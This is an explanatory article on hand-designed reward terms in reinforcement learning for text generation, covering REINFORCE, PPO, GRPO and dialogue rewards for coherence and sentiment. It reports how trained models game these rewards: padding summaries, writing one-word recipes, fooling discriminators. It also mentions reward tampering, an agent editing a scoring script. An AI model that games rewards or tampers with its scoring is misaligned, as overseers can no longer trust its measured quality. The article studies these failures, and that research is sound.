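# Hand-designed reward terms in reinforcement learning for text generation, and how models game them

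## How a text generator is trained with rewards

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Developers usually train one in stages. The model first learns to predict human-written text. Many developers later use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text, a scoring procedure gives each text a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring texts more probable.

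Some developers compute the reward with a second network trained to imitate human ratings. Others write the scoring rule themselves, such as one that counts words, checks a format or measures how positive a sentence sounds. These rules are called hand-designed reward terms. They take little compute, and anyone can read what they measure. But no such rule fully describes good writing, and training often exploits what it leaves out, so the score rises while the quality of the text stays the same or falls. Researchers call this reward gaming.

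### Predicting the next token

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text, with tokens w₁ to wₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

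$$P_\theta(\text{text}) = P_\theta(w_1) \times P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, explains, the usual first stage of training minimizes the negative logarithm of this product, averaged over a large body of text:

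$$L(\theta) = -\big[\log P_\theta(w_1) + \log P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) + \cdots + \log P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})\big]$$

Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's weights to make the human-written texts as probable as possible. The loss changes smoothly with the weights, so we can use calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each one. The result is the base model.

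### What prediction leaves out

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook AI Research, 2015) describes two weaknesses of maximum likelihood training for text generation. The first, which it calls exposure bias, is that the model continues only human text during training but has to continue its own text in use, so a poor word becomes context for the next one and errors accumulate. An earlier remedy fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the human sentence as the target, which can make the target word wrong. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the next target word is "walk", so the model is trained to repeat it.

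The other weakness is that the training loss scores one word at a time, while researchers judge the finished text. Two common scores compare that text with a human-written reference. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes output that is too short. ROUGE, from summarization, also counts shared word sequences; its recall version measures how many of the reference's sequences the output contains. Both scores are based on counts, so they don't change smoothly with the model's weights. A tiny change in the weights either leaves the chosen words the same or swaps one for another, which gives training no gradient to follow. Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing*, add that many different outputs can be equally good, which makes it hard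 to define a differentiable error.

Reinforcement learning addresses both problems, because the model trains on text it has generated and the score need not be differentiable.

### From a score to a gradient

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy: a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, where an action is a token. A rollout is a text that the policy generates during training and that then receives a score. Write x for the prompt, y for the reply and R(x, y) for the reward. The objective is the expected reward, meaning the average over all the replies the policy might give, weighted by their probabilities:

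$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, the sizes Ranzato and colleagues had in mind, the number of possible replies is astronomical. Training therefore relies on samples. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, turns samples into a gradient by way of a small identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applied to the objective, this gives

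$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x, y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The sum is the direction that makes the sampled reply more probable, and the reward R only sets how far to go in that direction. Hand-designed rewards are possible because training never differentiates R, so the reward can come from a word counter, a classifier or a person pressing a button.

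The raw formula gives noisy gradient estimates. If every reward is positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled reply, and it takes many samples to favor the good ones reliably. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of what the policy typically earns on that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled reply.

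Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to work from an untrained model, because a policy that picks words at random almost never produces a sentence worth reinforcing. They instead started with a model already trained with maximum likelihood. They then applied REINFORCE to the last few words of each sentence and gradually extended it toward the start. Compared with maximum likelihood alone, this raised ROUGE-2 (the version that counts word pairs) from 13.01 to 16.22 on news headlines, and BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation.

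Those gains are on the same scores that served as rewards, and such gains can be narrow. On headlines, the model trained on ROUGE reached a BLEU score of 5.80, below the 8.16 of the model with no reinforcement learning, while the model trained on BLEU reached 9.32. Nearly all later work still starts from a trained model. Many systems also keep the policy near its starting point, either with a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from the base model's, or with a mixed loss, which adds the text-prediction loss to the reinforcement learning loss.

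### PPO and GRPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, OpenAI) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a refinement of REINFORCE that recurs throughout the literature on text generation. PPO reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates and removes the incentive to move any action's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20 percent, from its value at sampling time. To compute advantages, PPO for language models normally trains a second network of similar size alongside the policy. This network, called a value model, predicts the reward still to come at each token.

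That second network is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. For each prompt the policy generates a group of G replies, and the group itself supplies the baseline. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of reply i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. (The mean includes the reply's own reward, which only shrinks the numerator by a constant factor.) In the basic version every token of a reply receives the same advantage, so a clumsy phrase in a high-scoring reply gets the same encouragement as the phrase that earned the score. The rest of the method follows PPO, including the limit on how far probabilities move.

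GRPO, with 64 replies per question, raised the DeepSeekMath model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. After training, the majority answer among several attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. In that experiment, reinforcement learning seems to have made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems.

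Old rewards can also work better with stronger starting models and newer algorithms. Early attempts to optimize BLEU led to unstable training and odd artifacts in the text. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU as a GRPO reward for general instruction following and matched the performance of training with a learned reward model. Human evaluators found the outputs of the two methods equally helpful. The paper attributes these results to better base models, high-quality synthetic references and the algorithm.

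### One update by hand

In a toy example with invented numbers, the prompt is "How was the film?" and the policy can only reply "wonderful", "fine" or "dull". It generates two rollouts, "wonderful" and "fine", and a sentiment scorer gives them rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the GRPO advantages are +1 for "wonderful" and −1 for "fine".

A language model computes a raw score for each word, then converts the scores into probabilities. Ranzato and colleagues give the gradient with respect to the raw scores. If the sampled word has advantage A and current probability p, the update changes its raw score by A × (1 − p) and every other word's raw score by −A times that other word's own probability.

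| | "wonderful" | "fine" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Push from the rollout "wonderful" (advantage +1) | +0.80 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Push from the rollout "fine" (advantage −1) | +0.20 | −0.50 | +0.30 |
| Average push | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Probability after a step of size 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The probability of "wonderful" rises and that of "fine" falls. The probability of "dull", which the policy never sampled, rises slightly because the probabilities must sum to one. In a real model, the update shifts the raw scores indirectly, by changing the weights, and affects many prompts at once, but it pushes the scores in the same direction.

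When a group has only two replies, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their rewards. Rewards of 0.61 and 0.60 would also have given advantages of +1 and −1. The other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by G − 1, gives 0.42 instead of 0.3 and advantages of about ±0.71. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of formula among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards. If all replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so a designed reward is useful only where it separates replies to the same prompt. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

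One variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and would keep advantages of ±0.3 in the toy case. Lambert writes that dividing gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all replies score alike, and that dropping the division removes this bias but weakens the signal from a hard prompt where only one reply succeeds.

### Which scores count as hand-designed

A hand-designed reward term is a scoring rule whose form a person chose. The simplest kind is an answer checker like the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which gives 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trains a model on mathematics problems without using correct answers, by rewarding the layout and length of its solutions. BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by its overlap with reference texts, are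 also hand-designed scoring rules.

A learned reward model is a network trained on human ratings or comparisons to predict how people would judge a text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains when to use one. If a function already defines the task, reinforcement learning can optimize that function directly. If the task depends on human judgment, people must first label samples, and a network trained on their labels then supplies the reward.

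The line between hand-designed and trained rewards is not perfectly clear. The sentiment scorer in the toy example would in practice be a ready-made classifier that learned from labeled data. It still counts here as hand-designed, because a person decided that positive replies should score higher and how to turn the classifier's output into a number, and nobody trained the classifier to recognize a good reply. This type of reward can fail because positivity is the wrong goal or because the classifier misjudges it. *DeepSeekMath* describes the reverse case, a trained reward model whose training labels came from a rule that checks answers.

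Some papers use "external" only for feedback from people, whereas Lambert applies it to any outside check, including a scoring function. Here it has the broader meaning and covers every score outside the text-prediction objective.

### Proxy rewards and reward gaming

All of these scores are proxy rewards, computable stand-ins for the quality people want. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) contrast the proxy with the true reward, which in practice is often human judgment. Reward gaming occurs when the proxy reward rises during training while the true reward stays level or falls. Their paper concerns rewards learned from human annotations, but the definition applies to any proxy reward, including hand-designed ones.

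ROUGE recall is an easy reward to game. *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that a longer summary has more chances to score, because the denominator, the number of word sequences in the reference, is fixed. A policy trained on recall alone can therefore get a higher reward by padding its summaries, which makes them worse for readers.

This failure differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. The model's padded summaries would score well on new articles too. Lambert makes the same distinction, explaining that the model does improve at the proxy and that the fault lies in what the proxy measures.

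Pang and colleagues avoid the more popular term "reward hacking" because it also covers reward tampering, in which a system changes the reward itself. An agent that edits the ROUGE script to return a perfect score is tampering with the reward, whereas a summarizer that pads its output leaves the script unchanged. Locking the script file would prevent the edit but not the padding.

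## Rewards for coherence and for keeping a conversation going

Early neural chatbots, trained only to predict the next turn of a dialogue, often gave replies such as "I don't know", which are common in the training data and fit almost any message. They also got stuck in loops, as in one sample where two copies of a model kept saying "See you later" to each other. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to fix both problems with three hand-designed rewards and with training on simulated conversations, so that a reply's reward could depend on the turns that followed it.

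### Three rewards for a chatbot

Each reward scores a reply a given two earlier turns, the same speaker's previous turn p and the other speaker's response q. Two of the rewards use probabilities P_old from an older model, which Li and colleagues had trained by maximum likelihood on about 80 million pairs of turns from subtitles and then left unchanged.

The first reward, ease of answering, relies on a list S of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". With N_s for the number of tokens in a dull reply s, it is

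$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s} \log P_{\text{old}}(s \mid a)$$

This is high when the old model gives the dull replies a low probability as answers to a.

Information flow penalizes a speaker for repeating itself. An encoder turns the speaker's last turn and its new one into vectors, h_p and h_a, and the reward is the negative logarithm of their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

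$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_p, h_a)$$

Semantic coherence adds two log-probabilities, each divided by the length of the text it predicts:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a} \log P_{\text{old}}(a \mid p, q) + \frac{1}{N_q} \log P_{\text{back}}(q \mid a)$$

P_back is a second model, trained on the same data with messages and replies swapped, so it estimates how likely the earlier message is given the reply. Li and colleagues call the sum a mutual-information score. The backward term gives "I don't know" a low score because that reply could follow almost anything and so makes no particular message likely.

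The total reward is 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃. Training began with the coherence score alone, using REINFORCE with a baseline and Ranzato and colleagues' gradual switch from maximum likelihood. Two copies of the resulting model then talked to each other, for two turns at first and later for up to five, with five candidate replies at each step. The update for each turn used the summed reward of the whole dialogue. For the opening messages, Li and colleagues kept the 0.8 million out of 10 million that were least likely to draw a dull response.

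### Two replies scored by hand

Suppose a speaker says "I bought a bike" and the partner asks "What color is it?" The table shows scores for two possible replies, using invented numbers and natural logarithms.

| | "It's red. Do you like it?" | "Have you fed the cat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering, r₁ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Cosine with "I bought a bike" | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Information flow, r₂ | 0.51 | 3.00 |
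| Forward log-probability per token | −1.50 | −2.00 |
| Backward log-probability per token | −2.00 | −2.50 |
| Semantic coherence, r₃ | −3.50 | −4.50 |
| Total | −1.12 | −1.00 |

The question about the cat gets the higher total, although its coherence score is a full point lower. The information-flow term has no upper limit as the cosine approaches zero (at zero or below, the logarithm is undefined). Every halving of the cosine adds 0.17 to the total, and in this example any cosine below about 0.08 offsets the lost coherence. New information about the bike would also lower the cosine, so the formula rewards it in the same way as a change of subject. How far a policy can exploit this depends on the encoder, which may rarely produce vectors so far apart.

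The forward half of the coherence score favors replies to which the old model gave high probability, and the old model tends to produce dull replies. The backward half offsets this, but a reply can probably raise its backward score by echoing the partner's words. Information flow does not penalize the echo because it compares only a speaker's own turns. The "See you later" loop came from a system that ranked its replies by forward and backward probability.

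The list contains eight dull replies. Li and colleagues reasoned that the model represents other dull replies similarly, and that avoiding these eight would therefore discourage the rest. The term also penalizes turns that invite a dull answer, but not the dull answer itself. In both of the paper's sample dialogues from the trained model, one speaker eventually says "I don't know what you are talking about."

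### What the judges preferred

Li and colleagues had three crowdsourced judges per item compare the trained model with one that used only the mutual-information score. On 500 single replies, the trained model won 40 percent of the comparisons and lost 36 percent, which is no real improvement. Judges found its replies easier to answer in 52 percent of comparisons and harder in 23 percent. On 200 simulated dialogues of five turns each, it won 72 percent and lost 12 percent.

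The large win on whole dialogues fits the aim of the training, but the weaker model's tendency to break down probably contributed. By the paper's automatic measure, the weaker model's dialogues lasted 3.40 turns on average before turning dull or repetitive, compared with 4.48 for the new model and 2.68 for plain maximum likelihood. Judges reading five turns would therefore often have seen the breakdown. The automatic measure is weaker evidence than the human judgments because it ended a dialogue when a speaker used one of eight listed dull phrases or repeated most of its last turn, which is close to what the first two rewards penalize.

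The new model scored 1.28 on BLEU, compared with 1.44 for the mutual-information model and 1.17 for plain maximum likelihood. Li and colleagues expected a low score because they had not trained the model to reproduce the reply in the data, and they doubted that BLEU tracks dialogue quality at all.

They also reported failures that follow from the formulas. Some conversations repeated in cycles longer than one turn. A speaker gave a name, then an age, then asked for the other's age, and the cycle began again. Because each speaker's successive turns differed, the information-flow term did not detect the repetition. The model sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic, which they attributed to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. It also tended to end its turns with a question, which makes them easier to answer but might tire a person. They acknowledged that a manually defined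 reward cannot cover every aspect of a good conversation, and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

Later researchers added terms for emotion to this scheme. As Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, Li and colleagues did not test the three original terms separately, so their experiment does not show which of them produced the results.

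### Coherence from the order of sentences

The sentences in a longer text can each make sense but be in an order that doesn't. In *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) built a reward for sentence order and tested it on cooking recipes. The model receives a title and a list of ingredients and has to write the steps.

They trained a network, which they call a teacher, to read a recipe sentence by sentence and output one vector. The training pushed the vector for a recipe in its original order away from the vector for the same recipe in reverse. Nobody rated any recipes. The researchers decided that the original order counts as coherent, and the network learned to recognize it, so this reward lies between a hand-written rule and a learned reward model. With f for the teacher's output, the reward for a generated recipe is

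$$r = \cos\big(f(\text{generated}), f(\text{original})\big) - \cos\big(f(\text{generated}), f(\text{reversed})\big)$$

One version scored the whole recipe and gave every token the same reward. Its BLEU-4 was lower than that of maximum likelihood training (4.25 against 4.74). A second version compared windows of three to six sentences and rewarded each sentence for how well it fitted with its neighbors. It reached a BLEU-4 of 4.88 and also matched the sequence of cooking actions in the human recipes better (5.60 against 4.83).

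For the human evaluation, Bosselut and colleagues added BLEU-4 to the sentence-level reward and asked three judges to compare recipes for 100 dishes. Judges preferred the new model's order of actions to the maximum likelihood model's by 45.3 to 37.7 percent. Against a model trained on BLEU-1, which counts single words, the result was even, at 40.3 to 41.0 percent. When the human recipe was longer than 100 words, the new model led clearly on correct use of ingredients (39.2 to 26.7 percent), but by only 44.2 to 43.3 percent on the order of actions, which the teacher was designed to improve.

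The policy also exploited the teacher. When it was trained on the reward alone, without the text-prediction loss, its entire recipe for chili grits was "Here." When the researchers left out the comparison with the reversed recipe, it learned to write "Serve." Subtracting that second cosine reduced the problem, presumably because it cancels any similarity that doesn't depend on the recipe's order. Mixing in the text-prediction loss at a weight of 3 percent also helped.

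The finished system still had a subtler fault. Given a strawberry pie with a pre-baked shell, the model baked the filled pie for ten minutes, whereas the human recipe chills it. The teacher rewards the usual sequence of steps, and pies are usually baked. It also adds up the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring their order, so "pour the milk into the flour" and "pour the flour into the milk" get the same score.

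### Discriminators for coherence and cohesion

Cho and colleagues objected that reversing the order of sentences is only one way to spoil a text. Five sentences can be arranged in 120 orders, 118 of which are neither the original nor its reverse. The team therefore trained two networks, called discriminators, on a wider range of bad examples. One scores coherence, which is how well all the sentences of a passage belong together, and the other scores cohesion, which is how well each sentence follows the one before.

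The model was given the first five sentences of a TripAdvisor hotel review or a Yelp review and had to write the next five. The coherence discriminator's negative examples were endings from other reviews, the correct ending with its sentences shuffled, and endings from other reviews with their sentences shuffled. The cohesion discriminator's negative examples were mismatched next sentences and sentences with their words shuffled. Unlike the coherence discriminator, it takes word order into account, which matters because "They explain everything to you" fits after a sentence about being greeted by hotel staff, but "You explain everything to them" does not.

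Each discriminator learned to score the real continuation above the bad ones. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the score of the generated text minus the average score of bad examples, with equal weight on coherence and cohesion. Ordinary text-prediction training continued at the same time.

In the human evaluation, on 200 TripAdvisor samples, judges preferred the new model to the maximum likelihood model by 37.2 to 31.8 percent on coherence and by 36.4 to 30.5 percent on cohesion. Human-written text beat the new model by about ten points on each. These figures exclude judges who chose the model's text over the human text more than 40 percent of the time, whom Cho and colleagues removed, reasoning that they were probably not reading. The rule may well have caught careless workers, but it also necessarily lowers the model's score against human text, and the gain of five or six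 points over maximum likelihood is small enough for the choice of judges to matter.

Cho and colleagues also tested the rewards separately, though only with automatic scores. On TripAdvisor, BLEU-4 rose from 0.19 to 0.27 with the cohesion reward alone, to 0.25 with the coherence reward alone, and to 0.24 with both, so combining them gave no extra benefit by that measure.

The discriminators were unreliable. The better coherence discriminator ranked the real ending of a TripAdvisor review above 100 false ones 26 percent of the time, and the cohesion discriminator did so 12 percent of the time. Both results are much better than chance, but a network can achieve that by matching topics. In one sample from the trained model, every sentence fits the topic of a hotel review, but the text praises the hotel's location near a marina and then says the marina has a swimming pool and a small gym.

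A later experiment shows that text can stay on topic without making sense. Sun, Yang and Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Improving Language Generation with Sentence Coherence Objective*, trained a classifier to tell whether two sentences came from the same paragraph, using random sentences as the bad examples. It was right 94 percent of the time, slightly more often than a human who judged 50 pairs. They then used its score as a reward for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given a prompt about severe breathing problems, the trained model wrote a long passage about pneumonia, burns and cardiac trouble that also recommended salt as a source of antibiotics. Sun and colleagues checked the outputs by hand and judged the text more consistent with its topic than GPT-2's own, but acknowledged that its wording was sometimes less natural. The classifier did not have to learn whether a passage made sense,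 because it was trained only to tell sentences from the same paragraph from random ones.

### Language models as judges of coherence

Recent systems often ask a large language model to score coherence, which catches some problems that older rewards missed. For example, "I'm 16" and "I'm 12" would probably have similar vectors, so cosine similarity is a poor test for contradiction, but a capable language model can recognize one.

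In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one of two models in a dialogue to play a person, such as a patient talking to a therapist, and kept the other fixed. A judge model marked each turn 1 if it agreed with the written description of the person and 0 otherwise, and the dialogue's score was the average over its turns. The researchers trained on this score, though they also defined a stricter one that gives a turn 0 if it contradicts any earlier turn.

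With PPO, the consistency score rose by 58.5 percent in open-ended conversation, 20.6 percent for simulated students and 37.6 percent for simulated patients. The same score served as the reward, but a human evaluation of ten dialogues supported the gains. The judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing with human raters in 75 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the task, while the raters agreed with each other in 71 to 75 percent. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the score may penalize justified shifts in tone or outlook. It could, for example, penalize a simulated patient for slowly improving in therapy.

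*Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for training a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, to write essays. For the first, a 72-billion-weight model graded each essay for logical flow, organization and balance. Its coherence grades for essays by high school students had a correlation of 0.47 with expert graders' scores, so they accounted for about a fifth of the variation. For the second, a parser drew a tree of how the parts of an essay relate, for example as cause or contrast, and a classifier used patterns in the tree, along with the text, to judge whether a human had written the essay. The parser handles only about 512 tokens at a time, so it cannot follow an argument across a long essay.

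Models trained with either reward beat the starting model and a model trained with a general-purpose learned reward, but another language model, GPT-4o, judged the essays. On summaries of government reports, ROUGE-1 rose from 53.2 to 55.5 with the graded reward and to 55.9 with the tree-based one, though ROUGE favors coverage, which can conflict with coherence. The graded reward also led to essays with more connectives, such as "therefore" and "moreover", and more headings, such as "Claim 1". These can help a reader, but they are also an easy way to make an essay look organized, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The two rewards barely correlated with each other, so at least one of them measures something other than general coherence.

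Some designers now build defenses against gaming into the formula. In *Right at My Level* (2026), a system that rewrites texts for language learners, a judge compares the output with a reference text and gives it a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r = \max\left(1 - \left(\frac{1 - s}{1 - \alpha}\right)^2, 0\right) - \beta J$$

α is the score at which the first part reaches zero, J is the share of words that the output and the reference have in common, and β sets the penalty for copying. With α at 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.96, 0.64 and 0. The judge is also instructed to mark down repetitive template phrases, but both defenses work only against tricks that the designers foresaw.

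Other projects use a learned reward model to judge coherence. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) combines a learned reward model for writing quality with hand-designed scores for length and format. The reward model for stories in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) agreed with human judgments of creativity 68 percent of the time.

### Rewarding a plan for the next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, found a way to use probability as a reward without favoring bland text. Their policy reads a summary of a novel so far, notes on its characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one, and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then computes the perplexity of the real next chapter, a measure that falls as the text becomes more probable, once with the plan and once without. The score is the percentage improvement:

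$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without it}}\right) \times 100$$

An improvement of 2 percent or more earns a reward of 1, and smaller ones earn 0.9, 0.5 or nothing. For instance, a plan that lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7 improves it by 1.5 percent and earns 0.9. Li's forward term rewarded replies that the old model already found likely. This reward instead depends on how much a plan raises the likelihood of a chapter by a professional author, so a dull plan gains little.

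The training data came from 22 novels, and people who work in creative writing compared the resulting chapters. Based on their choices, they were estimated to prefer the trained system to the same model without a plan 76.5 percent of the time, and to an untrained planner 64.7 percent of the time. The advantage over the model without a plan was mostly in creativity (81 percent) and language (80 percent). The figures were only 53 percent for plot and 47 percent for believable, consistent characters, so the evidence that this reward improves coherence is weak. Each comparison also rests on only 20 judgments. Across 60 judgments, the improvement score correlated with readers' preferences at 0.33.

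### Counting contradictions in long stories

Whole stories are harder to score. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduced a benchmark, ConStory-Bench, that sorts contradictions into five categories and 19 subtypes. A language model acts as the judge and must quote the conflicting passages. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a story-writing system, reports the result as errors per 10,000 words, because longer stories have more room for contradictions. It warns that even by this measure, a story much shorter than requested can look more consistent than it should.

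Very long stories benefit from the opposite error. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) found that one system's error rate fell by roughly 40 percent between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again by 100,000 words, because the judge could not list every contradiction in such a long text, not because the writing had improved. If the judge reported 10 errors in 20,000 words, it would report about 15 in 50,000, where a constant rate would give 25. The paper's remedy is to have the judge read the whole story but count only the contradictions that appear in a final stretch of fixed length. These are evaluation scores, but a policy trained on the uncorrected rate could raise its reward by writing more.

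*RLDE* (2026), a system for editing essays, deliberately uses its coherence measures only for evaluation, not as rewards. One measure is the average cosine similarity between the last sentence of each paragraph and the first sentence of the next. A policy trained on that measure could get a perfect score by ending every paragraph with the sentence that opens the next one.

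## Rewards for sentiment and emotional fit

A reply can be coherent and still have the wrong tone, like a cheerful answer to bad news. Researchers have tried three kinds of reward to change a chatbot's tone. The first uses a sentiment classifier to score how positive the reply is. The second measures the distance between the emotions of the reply and the message it answers. The third scores the reaction of the user, who may be a person or a language model simulating one.

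### Scoring how positive a reply is

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Sentiment for Sequence-to-Sequence Chatbot Response with Performance Analysis*, trained a chatbot to give more positive replies. Their starting model had learned from 3.7 million pairs of Twitter messages, and their classifier from 15 million tweets with positive or negative labels. The classifier was right 87 percent of the time and gave each reply y a score SC(y) between 0 and 1. On its own, such a score would favor "Great!" as an answer to everything, so the reward also included two measures of how well the reply fits the message x:

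$$R = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N_y} \log P_{\text{coh}}(y \mid x) + \beta \cdot D(x, y) + (1 - \alpha - \beta) \cdot SC(y)$$

P_coh comes from a separate dialogue model, much like the forward half of Li and colleagues' coherence reward. N_y is the length of the reply. D is a discriminator's score, from 0 to 1, of whether a message and a reply make a good pair. The weights α and β set the balance.

Thirty graduate students rated the replies, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They also scored the replies automatically, using retrained copies of the networks used to compute the reward.

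| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment, human rating | 0.161 | 0.698 |
| Positive sentiment, classifier | 0.543 | 0.777 |
| Coherence, human rating | 0.548 | 0.346 |
| Coherence, discriminator | 0.762 | 0.792 |
| Coherence, log-probability per token | −0.755 | −0.839 |
| Grammar, human rating | 0.999 | 0.925 |

The replies became much more positive, but people found them a much worse fit for the messages. The discriminator's score still rose, so the model had gamed one of the two reward terms meant to protect coherence. Retraining the discriminator for the evaluation did not help, probably because the new copy was trained on the same data and missed the same problems. Across the six systems in the paper, the correlation with human coherence ratings was 0.73 for the log-probability score but only about 0.39 for the discriminator's score.

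Other methods also reduced coherence. One system received the desired sentiment as an extra input and scored 0.705 on human-rated sentiment, but only 0.235 on coherence. Another rewrote finished replies, mostly by swapping single words such as "bad" for "good". It scored higher on coherence (0.435) and slightly lower on sentiment (0.627).

*Investigation of Sentiment Controllable Chatbot* (Lee, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, added two Chinese datasets and reported the reward weights, 0.3 for each coherence term and 0.4 for sentiment. The method worked well on the first dataset, which contained 1.7 million message-reply pairs with emotion labels. Human-rated sentiment rose from 0.583 to 0.734, while coherence barely changed, from 0.782 to 0.777. When a user said they had a good idea and felt newly confident in their intelligence, the original model replied that it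 could be an illusion and added a sobbing emoji, while the retrained model replied, "I agree."

On the same dataset, the researchers varied the reward weights and compared the automatic scores. With sentiment as the only reward, the classifier's score reached 0.992, and the discriminator's score fell from 0.664 to 0.589. The log-probability and discriminator terms are both called coherence, but moving 50 or 80 percent of the weight to the log-probability term left the discriminator's score almost unchanged (0.587 and 0.588). The score recovered to 0.641 only when the reward included the discriminator.

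The second Chinese dataset came from a Taiwanese web forum, where the only sentiment labels were readers' "like" and "boo" marks. Training raised the automatic sentiment score from 0.508 to 0.991, close to the maximum, but raised the human rating only from 0.637 to 0.645. The classifier that supplied the reward had an accuracy of 99.4 percent, but this figure is not very informative, because the researchers had first removed the examples on which an earlier classifier was unsure and appear to have tested the new one on what remained.

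Models can game rewards based on emotion words more crudely, by listing many of them. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions a person shows and rewards it for matching the words in human labels. The matching ignores synonyms, so extra words can raise the reward, as they can with ROUGE recall, and the model learned to produce long lists. To counter this, the paper multiplies the reward by a penalty that depends on how many words the model lists compared with the label.

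### Five rewards in live conversations

Lee's judges rated single replies. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead had people chat freely with the trained models. This is a harder test because people can type anything and will notice a repeated trick. The starting model had learned from 109,000 Reddit conversations. During reinforcement learning, it talked to a fixed copy of itself in seven-turn conversations, because longer ones tended to drift off topic.

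They designed five rewards:

- **Sentiment:** DeepMoji, a network that predicts which emojis would suit a text, scores the reply, and positive emojis raise the reward.
- **Questions:** a reply earns a reward if it contains both a question word and a question mark.
- **Repetition:** the model loses reward for reusing words from its own earlier turns, apart from common words and question words.
- **Similarity:** the reward is the cosine similarity between vectors for the reply and the user's message.
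- **Toxicity:** the model loses reward in proportion to the probability, according to a classifier, that the reply is toxic.

The experiment also compared two ways to apply a reward. One part of the model reads the conversation and produces a vector for the whole next reply, and another part turns this vector into words. Word-level training applies REINFORCE to the choice of each word. The paper's new method, called utterance-level training here, also treats the vector as an action and rewards it, so training can change the kind of reply as well as its wording.

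For the evaluation, Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 crowdworkers, who chatted with each bot for at least three turns and rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and how well it responded to what they had said. The table shows the sum of the four ratings, out of 28.

| Reward | Word-level training | Utterance-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 |
| Questions | 9.80 | 14.14 |
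| Repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 |
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 |
| Toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 |
| All five | 13.84 | 14.49 |

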